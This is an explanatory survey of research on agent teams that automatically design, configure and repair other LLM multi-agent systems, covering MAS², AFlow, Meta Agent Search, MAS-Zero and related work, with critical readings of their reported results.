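# Teams of AI agents that design, configure and repair other agent systems

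## What it means for agents to build agents

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps, calls tools and acts on the results. Since 2023, researchers have also used agents to design other agent systems. The designing agent writes the system that will answer the user's question, rather than answering it directly. In some projects, one agent plans the new system, another makes it runnable, and another repairs it when it fails.

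*MAS²* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a team of three agents that builds and repairs other agent systems: a generator, an implementer and a rectifier. Suppose a user asks for a short Python function. The generator drafts a small program in which code writers produce three attempts, a selector picks one, and a tester revises it against test cases. The generator leaves a blank wherever the program needs a language model, and the implementer fills in the blanks. In one example printed in the paper, the implementer chose two cheap models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-14B, for writing, the stronger GPT-4o for selecting, and GPT-4o mini again for testing. Then the program runs. In another example, with a workflow of the same shape, the program crashed because the selector returned an empty string instead of picking an attempt, and the code found no attempt under that name. The rectifier read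 the error log and added a fallback that sends the first attempt to the tester when the selector's choice is empty.

The example shows the division of labour well, but the fix is doubtful. According to the error log, the crash happened inside the call to the selector, whereas the fallback checks what the selector returns, so the new lines may not prevent the same error. The program also sets up three code writers but calls the same one three times, an odder flaw that the corrector did not fix.

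This example contains most of the field's vocabulary. The generator drafted a workflow, a program that determines which agents run, in what order, and what each receives. The workflow's ready-made building blocks ("write code", "pick the best answer", "test") are called operators, and the generator's instructions in MAS² forbid it to invent new ones. A template is a workflow with the models not yet filled in. An agent's backbone is the language model that runs it, and its harness, also called a scaffold, is the code, prompts and tools around that model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The distinction matters when interpreting test results because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out,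 a score for "an agent" is always a score for the model and harness together. Usage varies, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for what the model works from, such as its instructions and tools, and "harness" for what makes it run.

The meaning of "agent" varies. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from December 2024, reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own process, and calls systems that follow predefined code paths workflows. By that standard, the code writers in the example are single model calls, and even the generator, which reads one prompt and writes one script, barely qualifies as an agent. The literature on automated design uses the word more broadly and calls all of them agents.

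A crash is easy to notice, but designers need an evaluator to detect wrong answers from a program that runs smoothly. An evaluator is the code or model that scores a target system (the system under design), and its scores guide the design. A designer that tries many designs against the same questions will tend to find one that suits those questions and little else, so researchers keep back a held-out test, a set of tasks used only for the final score. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a model designed solvers for visual grid puzzles. The search used 20 puzzles, and the test used 60 others. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also restricts access to the test. Its designing agent gets feedback on a development set, while the test questions are in a separate container protected by a secret key, which enters the designer's workspace only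 after development ends.

### The four parts of a target system

Wang and colleagues describe a target system as M = ⟨R, P, T, B⟩. In the coding example, the letters stand for the following.

| Part | What it settles | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| R, the agents | Which roles exist | Code writers, a selector, a tester |
| P, the permitted messages | Who may send what to whom | Attempts go to the selector and its choice goes to the tester; the writers never see each other's attempts |
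| T, the tools | What the agents can use besides a model | Test cases, which the tester applies |
| B, the backbone assignment | Which model runs each agent | GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-14B for writing, GPT-4o for selecting, GPT-4o mini for testing |

The generator produces the template ⟨R, P, T⟩. The implementer then completes the system by assigning each agent in R one model from a fixed pool. The corrector may later change any part of the system. With the five models in the main MAS² experiments, a template with five agents has 5⁵, or 3,125, possible model assignments.

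The four-part description helps in asking which designing agent decides what, but it is less useful as a full specification. It leaves out the wording of the instructions, memory, and loops and branches, though the generator's code contains instructions and loops. *OOPMAS* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a system into a set of agents and a program that coordinates them, where each agent has its own role prompt, tools, backbone model with settings, and stored state. The corrector's fallback fits easily into this version as a line of the coordinating program, whereas in the four-part description it fits only awkwardly under messages, because it adds no agent, tool or model.

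### From hand-built systems to designing teams

People wrote the agents' roles and rules of exchange by hand in early multi-agent systems such as AutoGen (2023), a framework for applications in which several agents converse, and MetaGPT (2023), which gives copies of a language model different roles in a joint software project. Cheng and colleagues point out that this approach requires an expert to choose the agents and how they coordinate again for each new kind of task.

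Automation started with single parts of agent systems. DSPy (2023) leaves the pipeline as it is and searches for the prompts or worked examples that score best on a measure the user supplies. OPRO (2023) shows a language model earlier prompts with their scores and has it propose better ones. Other projects automated the pattern of communication (GPTSwarm, 2024) or the choice of model (MasRouter, 2025). Tuning parts is quick and often improves results, but the survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) warns that good prompts can make a poor structure look competitive. Prompt tuning also cannot add a missing agent, such as a tester.

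In 2024 Hu and colleagues went further and gave the whole job of design to one meta-agent, an agent whose output is another agent or agent system. It writes complete agents in Python, drawing on an archive of its earlier designs. Hu and colleagues argue for code because it widens the design space, the set of target systems that a designer can express. Python is Turing complete, meaning that it can express any computation, so the space includes every possible agent system. The meta-agent could therefore write any of them in principle, but this doesn't establish which ones it will find in the 25 rounds allowed on the grid puzzles. In 2025 *MAS-GPT* shortened the process to a single generation step that takes a user's question and outputs a multi-agent system.

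MAS² divides the job of designing an agent system among a team of agents. Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) present this as a new paradigm, and mainly criticise earlier automatic systems for generating a design once and running it unchanged whatever happens. But *AutoAgents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) already used a designing team, in which three fixed agents discussed each task and drafted a new team for it. A Planner proposed the members and the plan, an Agent Observer criticised the members, and a Plan Observer criticised the plan. Only the Planner wrote the design, whereas MAS² divides the design decisions among its agents and trains each role separately.

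The history is therefore easier to organize by idea than by date, though even that classification is open to dispute. Wang and colleagues class AgentVerse as hand-crafted, while Chen and colleagues had earlier credited it with generating its own agents.

Newer projects still divide the labour, but in different ways. Cheng and colleagues use one meta-agent to create the agents and another to write the workflow. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) separates planning, implementation and oversight. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) pairs a designer with an executor that runs the design, and trains the two together. *Meta-Agent* (2026) builds checks into both construction and execution, and reports that its designs sometimes perform worse than expert-made ones. These are all research projects, and in June 2026 Lu and colleagues still described advanced agent scaffolds as "almost exclusively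 hand-crafted".

### Managing, building and rewriting oneself

The word "meta-agent" causes trouble, because people use it for at least three jobs.

A manager agent assigns tasks to other agents. In the pattern Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a central model breaks a task down, delegates the pieces to worker models and combines their results. Wang and colleagues note that "meta agent" usually refers to this kind of coordinator, including the "CEO" agents of software-writing systems. Lu and colleagues instead use the term for builders, which produce other systems. They apply it to agent systems that "design, configure, or optimize agent systems". A self-rewriting system produces a changed version of itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) uses "meta agent" for the builder, but puts the builder and the task-solving agent into one editable program so that the builder can be improved too.

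A practical way to distinguish managers, builders and self-rewriting systems is to look at what each has produced or changed when it finishes. A manager produces an answer and leaves its workers as they were. A builder produces a program that can run without it. A self-rewriting system changes itself, so a modified designer handles the next task.

MAS² is a builder on this test, despite the words "self-generative" and "self-rectifying" in its subtitle. When the corrector intervenes, it edits the target system, and the generator, the implementer and the corrector itself stay unchanged throughout the task. Training does change them, and Ren and colleagues would count some training as self-improvement, since their definition covers lasting updates to a model's parameters from experience that the agent itself produced. The definition excludes temporary changes, such as a conversation history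 that the system discards after the task.

Real systems mix building and managing. In AutoAgents, the drafting agents build a team, and an Action Observer then manages it, assigning tasks and adjusting the plan as results arrive. A manager that writes a new prompt and picks tools for a new worker is also doing some building. The distinction is still useful because a manager's bad assignment spoils one task, while a bad design can stay in use long after the builder has finished.

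### When the design happens

Yue and colleagues classify systems by when their structure becomes final. Some systems fix it once per domain, before any user arrives. Hu and colleagues' meta-agent and AFlow (2024), which searches over combinations of operators, both produce one design for a whole class of questions in this way. Others fix it once per question, just before execution. FlowReasoner (2025), for example, composes a program from an operator library for every query. A third group settles it during execution, in response to what has gone wrong so far. MAS² designs a system for each question and, if the corrector intervenes, revises it during execution.

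The difference between a flexible design and one that changes can depend solely on when a rule was written. Yue and colleagues count a workflow with the built-in rule "if retrieval fails, retry once" as fixed, because the branch was there from the start. In the coding example, the corrector wrote the fallback after the crash, so it counts as design during execution. If the generator had written the same lines before the run, the design would have been complete from the start.

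Cheng and colleagues argue that building a new system for every question is worthwhile, because questions vary in difficulty even within one domain and real users mix domains. They tested this on 120 questions, split evenly between code, mathematics and question answering. AFlow scored 90% on the code questions and zero on the rest. OOPMAS scored 89.6% overall, compared with 71.5% for the best rival, Hu and colleagues' method.

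The gap is large, but the comparison favours OOPMAS in two ways. AFlow normally runs a separate search for each benchmark, so a mixed batch is not its intended use. More seriously, in the algorithm Cheng and colleagues published, the score on a question determines whether the system built for that question is repaired and tried again. The design is therefore guided by scores on the same questions used to produce the result, which a held-out test is meant to prevent.

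*Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026), by contrast, reports that a small set of the best workflows for each domain covers questions about as well as a method that designs a new workflow for each question. If "covers" means that at least one workflow in the set gets the question right, the system still has to choose the right workflow for each question, but that is a much smaller job than designing a new one.

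## Designing the structure: the generator

A generator's output depends on its design space and its method for finding a good design there. Researchers usually choose both before the first task arrives. A wide space contains more good designs than a narrow one, but also far more broken ones, and a program can check less of a design before its first run.

### What the generator can express

The generator in MAS² must write its design as a single Python class, using only the six operators listed in its prompt, which Wang and colleagues print in full. The operators are a general step that follows any written instruction, a web search, a programmer, a reviewer, a step that picks the best of several candidates, and a tool runner. The template below, written in that style, simplifies one of the paper's designs for Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, and repairs the last step.

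```
template ANSWER(question):
    writer_1 = Custom(model = ____)
    writer_2 = Custom(model = ____)
    selector = PickBest(model = ____)
    reviewer = Review(model = ____)

    a    = writer_1(question, "Answer in detail, with reasons.")
    b    = writer_2(question, "Answer briefly and directly.")
    best = selector(question, [a, b])
    return reviewer(question, best)
```

The upper half names the agents and leaves four blanks for the implementer to fill in. The lower half specifies where each message goes. Both drafts go to the selector, the selector's choice goes to the reviewer, and the reviewer's text is the answer.

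The ban on new operators is less restrictive than it sounds, because the operators sit inside ordinary Python, which leaves the control flow open, and the general step accepts any instruction. One MAS² design for BrowseComp+, a benchmark of hard research questions, loops up to three times, each time rewriting the search query, searching, reading the results and asking a model whether the evidence is sufficient. Still, the ban is somewhat at odds with Wang and colleagues' complaint that earlier systems were "confined to a predefined search space of atomic operators".

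Because operators have known inputs and outputs, a short script can confirm before the run that each operator exists, that each call supplies the inputs its operator needs, and that no model slot is missing. The script can't determine whether the design is good or, if the program has open-ended loops, whether it will ever stop.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gave its generator a list of seven operators and also tested it without them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the generator scored 93.1% without operators, compared with 93.5% with them in the main results. The operators mostly helped the search find good designs sooner. On an easy benchmark, at least, they don't seem to open up designs that the search couldn't otherwise reach.

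More of a design can be checked automatically when it is written as a declaration instead of a program. In *GEAR* (2026), people rather than a meta-agent fill in a specification of agents, modules and workflows. Before generating any code, the software reports errors, including references to undefined agents and conflicting options. In one example, a user marks the same module as both parallel and looping, and the validator prompts the user to choose one. *FlowScout* (2026) generates its workflows automatically, as graphs of model calls, tool calls and the dependencies between them. A script could search such a graph for a step whose input nothing produces. Plain graphs are less expressive than programs, however, and Zhang, Xiang and colleagues point out that they need extensions to represent conditions or parallel work naturally.

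A finite state machine is a middle option between the operator list and free code. In *MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, a model designs one for each type of task. This system is separate from MetaAgent-X and Meta-Agent. The textbook definition of a finite state machine is a tuple, M = (Σ, S, s₀, F, δ). Here Σ is the set of cases the system should handle, S the finite set of states, s₀ the starting state, F the set of final states, and δ the rule for moving from one state to the next.

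Each state contains an agent that does the work, its instruction, a condition verifier and a list of listeners. The verifier is a model call that uses the agent's prompt plus exit conditions in plain language. After the agent produces output, the verifier either moves the machine to another state or keeps it in the current one and returns feedback. The next state may be an earlier one, so a tester can send faulty software back to the programmer. The listeners are the agents that receive the state's output in their memory.

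Zhang, Liu and Xiao argue that the usual multi-agent structures are restricted versions of this machine. A chain of agents has one exit per state and no way back. A debate can return only from the last speaker to the first, and a system with a central coordinator has one verifier for all its states. Their argument seems right about the order of steps, but the machine is in one state at a time, so it doesn't naturally represent agents that work in parallel.

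A script can check that every transition leads to an existing state and that at least one path leads from the start to a final state. It can't predict which path a run will take, because a model evaluates the exit conditions at run time, so MetaAgent caps the number of transitions.

With GPT-4o throughout, the generated system passed 85% of the checks on five small software projects, compared with 35% for the hand-built MetaGPT. When Zhang, Liu and Xiao removed the ability to return to earlier states, the score fell to 35%, the same as MetaGPT's, which suggests that most of the improvement came from this ability. The test was small, though, with four checks per project. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the system scored 60%, against 55% for the best prompting method. This advantage came from the search engine and the code interpreter, because the system scored only 52%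 without tools.

Free program code is the widest design space. Hu and colleagues supply a framework of under 100 lines, with functions for querying models and formatting prompts, and the meta-agent writes a single function that takes a task and returns a response. The function may contain anything Python allows. Designs written this way are also the hardest to check. A script can test the syntax and flag unused variables, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will finish. Running the design is the main way to learn what it does.

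### How the generator finds a good design

The simplest method is to write one design and use it. The alternatives try several designs and compare them. Most do this on sample questions with known answers, but *MAS-ZERO* (Ke, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does it on the user's own question, without an answer key. The main results below use different models and benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

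| Method | Designs tried | Models | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive loop, Hu and colleagues, 2024 | 30 per subject | GPT-4 designs, GPT-3.5 runs | 53.4% on multilingual maths; best hand-made agent 39.0% |
| Tree search, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 20 per benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet designs, GPT-4o mini runs | Average of 80.3 on six benchmarks; best hand-made method 76.0 |
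| Redesign for each question, Ke and colleagues, 2025 | 5 per question, plus 4 standard methods | GPT-4o does both | Average of 42.0% on competition maths and GPQA; AFlow 33.9% |
| Single pass, Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 1 per question | Trained Qwen3-8B designs, a pool including GPT-4o runs | 89.3% on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions; next best system 86.0% |

The archive loop of Hu and colleagues, called Meta Agent Search, runs as follows.

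1. The archive starts with known agents, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes it as code. It then reviews its own draft twice to make sure that the design is new.
3. The new agent runs on validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta-agent revises it, up to five times.
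4. The agent enters the archive with its score, and the loop starts again.

The archive keeps weak designs as well as strong ones because a weak design can contain an idea that is useful later. In the run on grid puzzles, the best agent combined three ideas about feedback from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well when it first appeared. However, later experiments found that showing a designer all its past designs can hurt.

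The gains depended heavily on the subject. On reading comprehension, the discovered agents scored 79.4, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-made agent. On science questions they scored 34.6% against 31.6%, with error margins of about three points on each side. Hu and colleagues suggest that the science questions required knowledge that GPT-3.5 lacked and that no arrangement of agents can supply.

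AFlow replaces the flat archive with a tree in which every node is a complete workflow. The search starts by running a blank template five times on the validation questions and keeping the questions whose scores vary most from run to run. In each round it picks an existing workflow, and a model makes one change to it, either to a prompt or to the code that connects the steps. The model chooses the change after reading how earlier changes to that workflow affected its score, along with logs of wrong answers. The new workflow runs five times on the validation questions and joins the tree below its parent. The search ends after 20 rounds, or sooner if the best scores stop rising.

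The formula for picking a workflow mixes chance with merit:

```
P(i) = λ · (1/n) + (1 − λ) · exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))
```

Here n is the number of candidate workflows, s_i is the score of workflow i, and s_max is the best score. Setting λ = 0.2 spreads a fifth of the probability evenly across the candidates. The rest goes mostly to the highest-scoring workflows, and α = 0.4 sets how strongly it favors them. If three workflows score 90, 85 and 80 in percentage points, the search picks the first about 76% of the time, the second 16% and the third 8%. The blank template always remains a candidate, so the search can start over at any point. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues call this a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind many game-playing programs. It's a loose variant because the formula doesn't use the number of times the search has visited each node.

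In one run on GSM8K, for example, rounds 2 and 3 added operators, and rounds 8 and 10 improved prompts. Accuracy fell in round 5, which added a reviewer that changed answers without reasoning about them, and again in round 14, when a step for rephrasing the problem focused too narrowly on the word "discount".

The paper's headline gain of 5.7% over hand-made methods is relative; the absolute gain is 4.3 points. The paper also reports that Hu and colleagues' method averaged only 67.2, below the 72.8 that GPT-4o mini scored by answering directly. This second result seems to be weak evidence about how good the method is, because two rival teams' reruns of it with GPT-4o mini differed by about 28 points on hard problems from the MATH benchmark. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues got 35.4%, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFactory*, got 63.0%. Both teams measured 48.6% for the plain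 model.

A search like this costs money before the resulting workflow answers any questions. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about 44 US dollars for one AFlow search of at most 20 rounds. The user pays for the search once and can reuse the workflow, though perhaps not with every model. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 94.7% with the workflow AFlow had found using that model and 90.8% with one found using DeepSeek-V2.5. The gap is about five problems. If it is real, the best structure depends partly on which models will fill it, which is a reason not to leave the model names blank.

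MAS-Zero uses no validation questions. It first answers the user's question with four standard methods: chain-of-thought, a vote over several chain-of-thought answers, a debate between agents, and repeated self-correction. The meta-agent then splits the question into subtasks and assigns each a small system, which it builds by rewiring these four methods or changing their settings. It runs the result and reads the intermediate outputs to check whether each system could solve its subtask and whether the subtasks together cover the whole question. An agent can also flag its subtask as too hard. The meta-agent uses this critique in its next design. After five rounds, it ranks the nine candidate answers by how often they occur, discards the invalid ones and picks one.

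Choosing the final answer matters more than redesigning the system. When Ke and colleagues took the last design's answer, the average fell from 42.0% to 20.3%, below the 27.1% of a single chain-of-thought call, so five rounds of criticism did not reliably produce a good system. The designed systems did add useful candidates, since choosing among only the four standard answers gave 34.4%.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the evidence for MAS-Zero. The paper's text gives its lead over AFlow as 13 points, but the table gives 8, and half of that average comes from just 24 competition maths problems, of which MAS-Zero solved eight and AFlow five. Ke and colleagues also report that a perfect judge of the candidates would raise the GPQA score to nearly 95%, and they see large room for improvement there. But GPQA questions have four options, and nine independent random guesses would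 include the right one about 92% of the time. With the stronger o3-mini in all roles, MAS-Zero's lead over plain debate shrank to about one point.

The generator in MAS² designs a system in a single pass, with no score to guide it, because it was already trained on scored designs. Design is therefore fast and takes little compute, but any mistake goes into the running system, where only the corrector can catch it. Training also doesn't guarantee a good design. In Ke and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o, MAS-GPT, an earlier single-pass generator, averaged 28.9%, slightly above one chain-of-thought call and slightly below a vote over several.

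All four methods need a competent designer, though the models that run the design seem to matter more. In MAS-Zero, replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini as the designer raised the average from 42.0% to 48.4%, while using o3-mini to run the design as well raised it to 83.4%. Zhang, Liu and Xiao also found that the models running the design mattered more, in tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Small models struggled as designers for MAS-Zero and often wrote Python with syntax errors. Yet the generator in MAS² is a small model, with 8 billion parameters. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the whole system scored 85.2% with the trained generator and 79.0% with the same model untrained. The untrained model was usable too, perhaps partly because the short operator list leaves less code to get wrong.

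### Generators in 2026

Several projects from 2026 give the generator more to decide. In AgentFactory, it also chooses how to train the models. In each round, a language model plans the next system from the record of earlier ones, fine-tunes (further trains) a model on data it selects, and writes the workflow as code. The user sets targets for several measures, such as accuracy and cost, and the search stops when a system meets all of them or after 20 rounds.

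A run on FinEval, a test of financial knowledge, started at 62.3%. Four rounds of workflow changes raised the score to 66.7%, and fine-tuning on financial data then raised it to 72.5%. In round 11 the designer identified some questions as mathematical and added maths data, which brought the score to 74.6%. Later rounds passed the target of 75% and cut the cost from $1.14 to $0.60. Training the model raised the FinEval score more than changing the workflow did, but across all eight benchmarks workflow design alone did better than fine-tuning alone. The full method beat workflow design alone by 8.2% and fine-tuning alone by 12.7%.

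Zhang, Wang and colleagues report an average lead of 9.1 points over earlier automatic methods when every method used Llama 3.1 8B. The lead was about five points when GPT-4o mini was also available. The training data included the benchmarks' own training questions, and the earlier methods could not train a model on them. The comparison therefore supports letting the generator train models more than it supports the search itself. The models tested also date from 2024, and stronger ones may gain less from a few hours of fine-tuning.

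*AutoDesign* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the long, open-ended job of turning a scientific paper into a conference poster. An inner loop drafts a poster, criticises it and revises it. An outer loop improves the harness that runs the inner one. In each outer round, a coding agent looks for recurring failures in past runs and edits exactly one of five parts of the harness: context and memory, tools, runtime, orchestration, or feedback. Because only one part changes, it's clear what caused a gain or a loss.

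The edit then has to pass a gate. If J stands for the average quality of the posters, the outer loop accepts a new harness H′ in place of H only when

```
J_train(H′) > J_train(H)   and   J_dev(H′) ≥ J_dev(H)
```

The coding agent never sees the results on the development papers, so it can't tune the harness to them. Over seven days the loop ran at least 123 rounds and accumulated 54 updates.

On 100 papers, Claude Code with the finished harness scored 78.3, compared with 70.0 for Claude Code alone with the same model. The posters became denser and more readable, but they scored lower on aesthetics and use of figures. Volunteers who didn't know which system had made each poster still preferred the new ones in about 61% of comparisons with Claude Code alone. Their preference is useful support because the automatic score correlates only weakly with human taste (0.34).

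Other projects change the search or the designer's instructions. *HierFlow* (2026) divides the problem into subtasks at an upper level and runs a small tree search for each one at a lower level, starting from a direct attempt at an answer. *Skill-MAS* (2026) leaves the designer's model unchanged and revises its written guidance based on past results. The revision prompt forbids code details and examples from particular domains, presumably so that the advice carries over to new tasks. *AgentFactory* (2026) describes a second system of that name, whose generator in effect writes its own list of operators by building agents for particular problems, saving them as Python code and improving them when similar tasks expose their limits.

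### Common faults in generated designs

Generators tend to build structures that are too complex. The first state machines in MetaAgent often failed because they had far too many states, and long chains of needless steps filled the agents' inputs with text. Zhang, Liu and Xiao therefore added a pass in which a model compares every pair of states and merges those whose agents have similar roles, until no more can be merged. Without this pass, the score on a set of machine-learning tasks fell from 0.83 to 0.61. MAS-Zero addresses the same problem by keeping the answers from simple methods as candidates until the end.

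Some generated parts do nothing. In a mild case, the coding example from MAS², only one of the three code writers ever runs. The original version of the Natural Questions template above is worse. Two agents draft answers, a third picks one and a fourth reviews it, but the program then calls a fifth agent to write the final answer without passing it the reviewed text. Unless the operators share information in a way the program doesn't show, the first four agents have no effect on the result, and the user pays for four unnecessary model calls. A printed design for HotpotQA has the same flaw. Neither program crashes, so nothing prompts a repair, and the final answer may well be right anyway. A simple script could catch the fault before the run by looking for outputs that no later step uses.

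Generators also settle early on one pattern, in which the system produces several attempts, picks one and then reviews or tests it. Four of the five example designs that Wang and colleagues print follow this pattern. Hu and colleagues' search arrived at much the same arrangement in its third round on the grid puzzles, and later designs tended to build on it. AFlow reinvented the several-attempts part on GSM8K even without operators. The pattern may be good, since a vote over several answers was the best hand-made method in AFlow's comparison. But the designing models were also trained on a great deal of writing about it, so they may return to it because it is familiar, and the search would look the same in either case.

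The remedies so far are modest. AFlow can return to the blank template, and Hu and colleagues instruct their meta-agent to look for interestingly new designs. Luo and colleagues found that their coding agent could settle too soon on a merely satisfactory harness, and progress then stalled. They let a person make a general suggestion without editing any code. In the run they show, the score for one paper's poster levelled off under automatic search and rose again after the person's advice.

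## Making the design run: the implementer

The implementer has more work when the generator leaves more open. In MAS², the implementer only chooses a model from a list for each blank in the template. In other systems, it also writes the agents' instructions, connects their tools, limits what those tools may do and tests the result, which is closer to ordinary software development.

### Choosing a model for each agent

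Wang and colleagues write the choice as a function from agents to models:

```
φ : R → L,   with φ drawn from π_imp( · | template, L, Q)
```

Here L is the pool of available models and Q is the user's question. The function φ assigns one model to each agent in R. Several agents may share a model, and some models may go unused. The implementer, π_imp, is a Qwen3-8B model with further training that takes the template, the pool and the question as input and produces one assignment.

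The implementer receives the generator's Python code with a short description of each model and operator, and it returns the same code with model names in the blanks. Its instructions forbid any other change. It doesn't test an assignment before returning it, so it relies on those descriptions and its training.

With five agents and five models, there are 3,125 ways to assign models to agents, and testing them all on 100 sample questions would take 312,500 runs. Adding three more models would raise the number of assignments to 32,768. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) gives this growth in the number of possible designs as the reason many automatic design systems use the same model for every agent.

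An implementer that does test its choices can avoid most of these runs by changing one model at a time. LLMSelector, the method in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), starts with a randomly chosen model in each part of the system. It then tries every model in one part while the other parts keep theirs. It does this separately for each training question, adopts the assignment that comes out most often, and moves on to the next part. It stops when a full round changes nothing or the budget runs out. With five parts and five models, a round takes 25 trials per question, while testing every combination would take 3,125. The method can miss a pair of changes that help only when made together.

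In the coding example, which comes from HumanEval, the trained implementer filled the five blanks as follows, in simplified form:

```
writer_1 = WriteCode("gpt-4o-mini")
writer_2 = WriteCode("qwen3-14b")
writer_3 = WriteCode("gpt-4o-mini")
selector = PickBest("gpt-4o")
tester   = Test("gpt-4o-mini")
```

Using the stronger GPT-4o as the selector makes sense, because a bad pick goes straight to the tester, while one bad attempt does little harm if another is good. Using cheaper models as writers also loses little accuracy on this benchmark, since GPT-4o mini alone solved 87.8% of the problems and GPT-4o alone solved 89.6%, a gap of about three problems out of 164. MAS² solved 97.0%, only about one problem more than the 96.3% solved by a vote over several GPT-4o answers.

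If the program calls only its first writer, as the similar MBPP program does, Qwen3-14B never runs. Only three of the five blanks would then affect the answer, leaving 125 meaningfully different assignments to choose from. The implementer's instructions don't allow it to fix this.

MAS² doesn't always give the judge the strongest model. In its HotpotQA workflow, Qwen2.5-72B writes the drafts and the smaller QwQ-32B selects one. *Dr. MAS* (2026) provides some evidence for giving the judge the stronger model. It describes a three-agent search team in which a verifier sits above a search agent and an answer agent. Switching the two lower agents from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion-parameter one barely changed performance and cut the API cost by 41.8%. But the experiment compared only these two arrangements, so it doesn't show that the verifier needs the larger model more than the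 other agents do.

Roles that look routine can also need a good model. *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent that calls a separate summariser when its working history gets too long. The agent solved 26 of 50 long tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet as the summariser and 22 with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the summaries had the same format and similar lengths. Four tasks is a small difference, but in the paper's printed example, Haiku's summary left out which phases of the work were finished.

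The right model for an agent may also depend on the agent's instructions, which the MAS² implementer can't touch. Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, present UniMASO, which searches over prompts and models together. It compares each proposed change with the current version at three levels: the agent's own output, the outputs of the agents that read it, and the final answer. The weighted result is a score U, where 1/2 means no better and no worse than the current version. The search continues from a candidate only if

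```
U · η^(−λ) > 1/2
```

where η is the candidate's cost divided by the current cost, and λ = 0.2. A candidate that doubles the cost needs a score above 0.57, while one that costs a tenth as much needs only 0.32. A cheap model can therefore survive this step even when its results are somewhat worse.

MAS² assigns models before the run starts. In *ProgRouter* (2026), a coordinator sends out agents step by step during the run, and each role has its own list of eligible models. This lets the choice of model depend on how the work is going, but switching models partway has drawbacks. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) tested alternating between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5 at every handoff. Compared with using DeepSeek throughout, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 78.0% on one benchmark and fell from 66.3% to 64.5% on another, and the system used more tokens on both. The test did not include a run with GPT-5 alone,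 so the gain on the first benchmark may simply come from using GPT-5 for some of the steps.

Mixing models also prevents a common way of saving computation. A language model can store its internal calculations for text it has already processed (the KV cache), but a different model can't reuse them. If a job has five steps, and each adds 1,000 tokens and needs everything before it, one model would process 5,000 input tokens in total, while five different models would process 15,000.

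### Gains over the best single model

Wang and colleagues tested whether MAS² could use models it had not seen in training. They added pairs of stronger models, drawn from Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the original pool without retraining anything, and also ran each new model alone. The table compares MAS² with the best single model in each pool on MATH and on Bamboogle, a set of multi-step factual questions.

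| Models added | MATH, best single model | MATH, MAS² | Bamboogle, best single model | Bamboogle, MAS² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | QwQ-32B, 65.6% | 71.3%, $0.74 | GPT-4o, 49.6% | 67.2%, $0.15 |
| Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini, 87.3%, $1.22 | 88.6%, $2.22 | GPT-5 mini, 80.8%, $0.21 | 82.5%, $0.53 |
| Qwen3-Coder and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Coder, 69.7%, $0.54 | 84.8%, $15.47 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.2%, $2.27 | 84.2%, $2.57 |
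| GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini, 87.3%, $1.22 | 90.6%, $16.14 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.2%, $2.27 | 84.0%, $2.73 |

Wang and colleagues compare the 88.6% that the combined models scored on MATH with the 69.7% that Qwen3-Coder scored alone, a difference of almost 19 points. But GPT-5 mini alone scored 87.3%. Combining the models added only 1.3 points to that and raised the cost by 82%, so nearly all of the 19 points came from having a better model in the pool. The MATH workflow printed in the paper is consistent with this, since GPT-5 mini fills three of its five slots, including the selector and the final reviewer.

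The paper's headline gain of "up to 15.1%" with unseen models appears to come from the third row, where 84.8 minus 69.7 is 15.1. That system beat both added models, but it cost about 29 times as much as Qwen3-Coder alone. GPT-5 mini alone scored higher for less than a tenth of that system's price. Gemini's own score of 68.0% on MATH looks surprisingly low for such an expensive model. Perhaps some of its answers were cut off or in the wrong format, in which case the workflow may have recovered points the model should have had anyway.

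On Bamboogle, the advantage over the best single model was 17.6 points with the original pool and at most 1.7 points with the stronger pools. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so 1.7 points is about two questions.

The test shows that MAS² can use new models without retraining, which matters because model pools change often. It is weaker evidence of the implementer's skill, because Wang and colleagues didn't run the same workflows with GPT-5 mini in every slot. The small gains could therefore come from the structure, the mix of models, or both.

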